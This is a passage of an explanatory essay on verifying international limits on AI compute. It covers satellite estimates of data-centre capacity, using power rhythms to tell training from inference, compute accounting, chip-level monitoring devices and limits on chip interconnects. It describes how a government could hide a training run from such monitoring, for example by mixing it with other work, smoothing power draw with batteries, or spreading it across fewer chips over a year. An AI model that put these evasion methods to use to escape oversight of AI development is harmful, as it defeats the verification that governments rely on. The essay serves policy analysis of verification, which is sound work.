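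Newer chips don't always provide more computing per megawatt. Horinger currently has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but the building due to open there in 2028 would add only about 270 per megawatt, even though Huawei plans to fill it with a later chip. Epoch AI's measure counts only peak 8-bit calculations, so the later chip may have advantages in memory or networking that the measure doesn't include.

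Computing capacity per megawatt is rising at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continued, computing capacity per megawatt would double about every 23 months. A site whose power was capped by an agreement that never lowered the cap could therefore still double its computing capacity roughly every two years.

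The share of time that equipment is in use matters for data centres as it does for centrifuges. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Thermal images might narrow this range for a particular site. SatVu says its images can show which substations and cooling systems are under load, according to DataCentreNews UK, and this is plausible because data centres give off so much heat.

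Power use is still only a rough guide to the number of calculations, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. For some rules, this hardly matters. Suppose an agreement limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations, about ten times what they give for the largest AI systems of 2024. Horinger's chips have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If they averaged 40 percent of that, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would reach the limit in:

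10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) = about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

Across the confidence interval, Horinger could break the limit in 10 to 41 days, so a more accurate chip count would not help much. Outsiders would need to know what the chips were doing during that time.

### Training, serving users or something else

Images can help distinguish AI from ordinary computing. An AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Horinger's third zone consists of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the image that Cottier and Bye published, one has only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling. Nothing had changed for at least six months, so the buildings did not seem to be waiting for more equipment. Cottier and Bye reasonably concluded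 that the buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. There is no comparable clue for telling one centrifuge hall from another.

Dense cooling does not prove that a building is used for AI, however, because cryptocurrency mines and scientific supercomputers also need it. At Horinger, the stronger evidence came from Huawei's documents, which describe servers designed for training large models and for inference (running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions).

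The same chips can be used for training and inference, just as the same centrifuges can make LEU or HEU. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) finds that the two need comparable amounts of power but use it differently over time. A training run keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies with users' requests. Hourly electricity readings might therefore distinguish them. However, a satellite image captures only one moment, and an owner could disguise a training run by mixing it with other work.

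Power use during training also rises and falls in a regular pattern, because the chips calculate, exchange their results and start again together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises research by Patel and colleagues, which found that these shared peaks left only about 3 percent of a training system's power capacity spare, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

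*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a program that would search electricity meter readings for this rhythm, even if its pace drifted. Its tests used simulated power data because real measurements were not available. It also considers how an operator might hide the rhythm and what that would cost. Some operators may already be weakening the signal for ordinary reasons. Galaxy, a large data centre campus in Inner Mongolia, has batteries that smooth its load, so a meter between the batteries and the grid would record less of the variation.

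### Which rules outsiders could check

| Rule | Could outsiders check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres above a set size | Yes, for large sites | Small sites and converted buildings |
| Limit on a site's total power | Roughly | Cooling that is hidden or misidentified |
| Limit on a site's computing capacity | To within a factor of about two | Unknown chips and empty racks |
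| Limit on the size of a training run | No | The same chips can train or serve users |
| Safety tests before a model's release | No | Testers need the model itself |
| Ban on certain AI research | No | Research may need few chips |

Outsiders can check compliance only with rules about things they can see and count. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12. Outsiders can also use images to check an owner's claims about construction. The developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month.

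Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for choosing rules that can be checked with the available evidence. Baker describes how, under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's ready-to-use weapons without inspections, using satellites and presumably spies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that treaties from SALT I to New START also barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. An AI agreement could similarly forbid governments to conceal cooling equipment and substations. This would make limits on construction and power easier to check, but would do little to help check rules on research, because data centres and chips are the only part of AI research with much of a physical footprint.

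### What access would add

Proposals to check the remaining rules usually start with declarations. Owners would report their chips and what they used them for, and verifiers would look for gaps or false entries. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A count would remove most of the uncertainty in an estimate like the one for Horinger, but inspectors still couldn't tell from it which of the two jobs the servers were doing.

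Scher and Thiergart describe a way to find out which, called "compute accounting". The owner keeps a record of every job, and the verifier repeats parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little is left for a secret training run. In the Horinger example, a run that broke the limit took 18 days, or 5 percent of a year. The owner could spread the same run over a year by using a twentieth of the chips, so verifiers would have to account for more than 95 percent of the site's capacity to rule it out. Estimates of power use from satellite images are far too inaccurate for that.

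Baker and colleagues propose chip features and attached devices that could help. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, but existing chips with weak security might need replacing. Network taps and power sensors could be added to existing chips. The taps could read the data that chips exchange, and the sensors could show whether the declared jobs added up to the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea behind the sensors with measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including cases where training was hidden inside declared inference. These measurements are firmer evidence than a simulation, but the sensors would have to be installed inside the data centre.

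Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a determined government, though inspectors might do better if they could briefly see the code and learn what each declared job looked like in the readings. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group but a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough to send answers to users, but not to exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train across many groups. Verifiers would then only have to check the cables and network equipment, which is easier than interpreting the chips' activity.

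Verifiers need a different kind of access to check compliance with rules on model tests. They have to know that the model they test is the one the owner uses, and the owner has to know that the verifiers cannot steal it. Secure areas inside some chips could help with both. Scher and Thiergart warn that even with these, tests for many important properties may remain unreliable.

Most of this equipment isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

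### What could replace the visit and the photographs

The best information about North Korea's centrifuges came from Hecker's visit and from photographs the state chose to publish. Visits to data centres can be similarly useful. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, toured the Galaxy campus in September 2026, after its first 120 megawatts had been completed. They learned that it has no central chiller plant, as is common in the region. Anyone estimating power from cooling equipment would need to know that. Better information from inside would also help at the national level. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

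Analysts could identify the chips from photographs of server racks, which would also help them estimate the number, and companies sometimes publish their own counts. But owners might exaggerate to impress investors, and a government bound by an agreement might understate what it had. Either might also photograph only some of its halls, as North Korea may have done.

Even a genuine photograph of a data centre would reveal less about its purpose than one of a centrifuge hall does. Analysts can compare cascades with known designs, but a rack of AI chips may look the same whether it is training a model or serving users. The clearest public sign of a training run is the finished model, which outsiders can test once its owner releases it. But a government that trained a model in breach of an agreement could keep it for its own use, and outsiders would then probably have to learn of it from someone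 who had worked on it.
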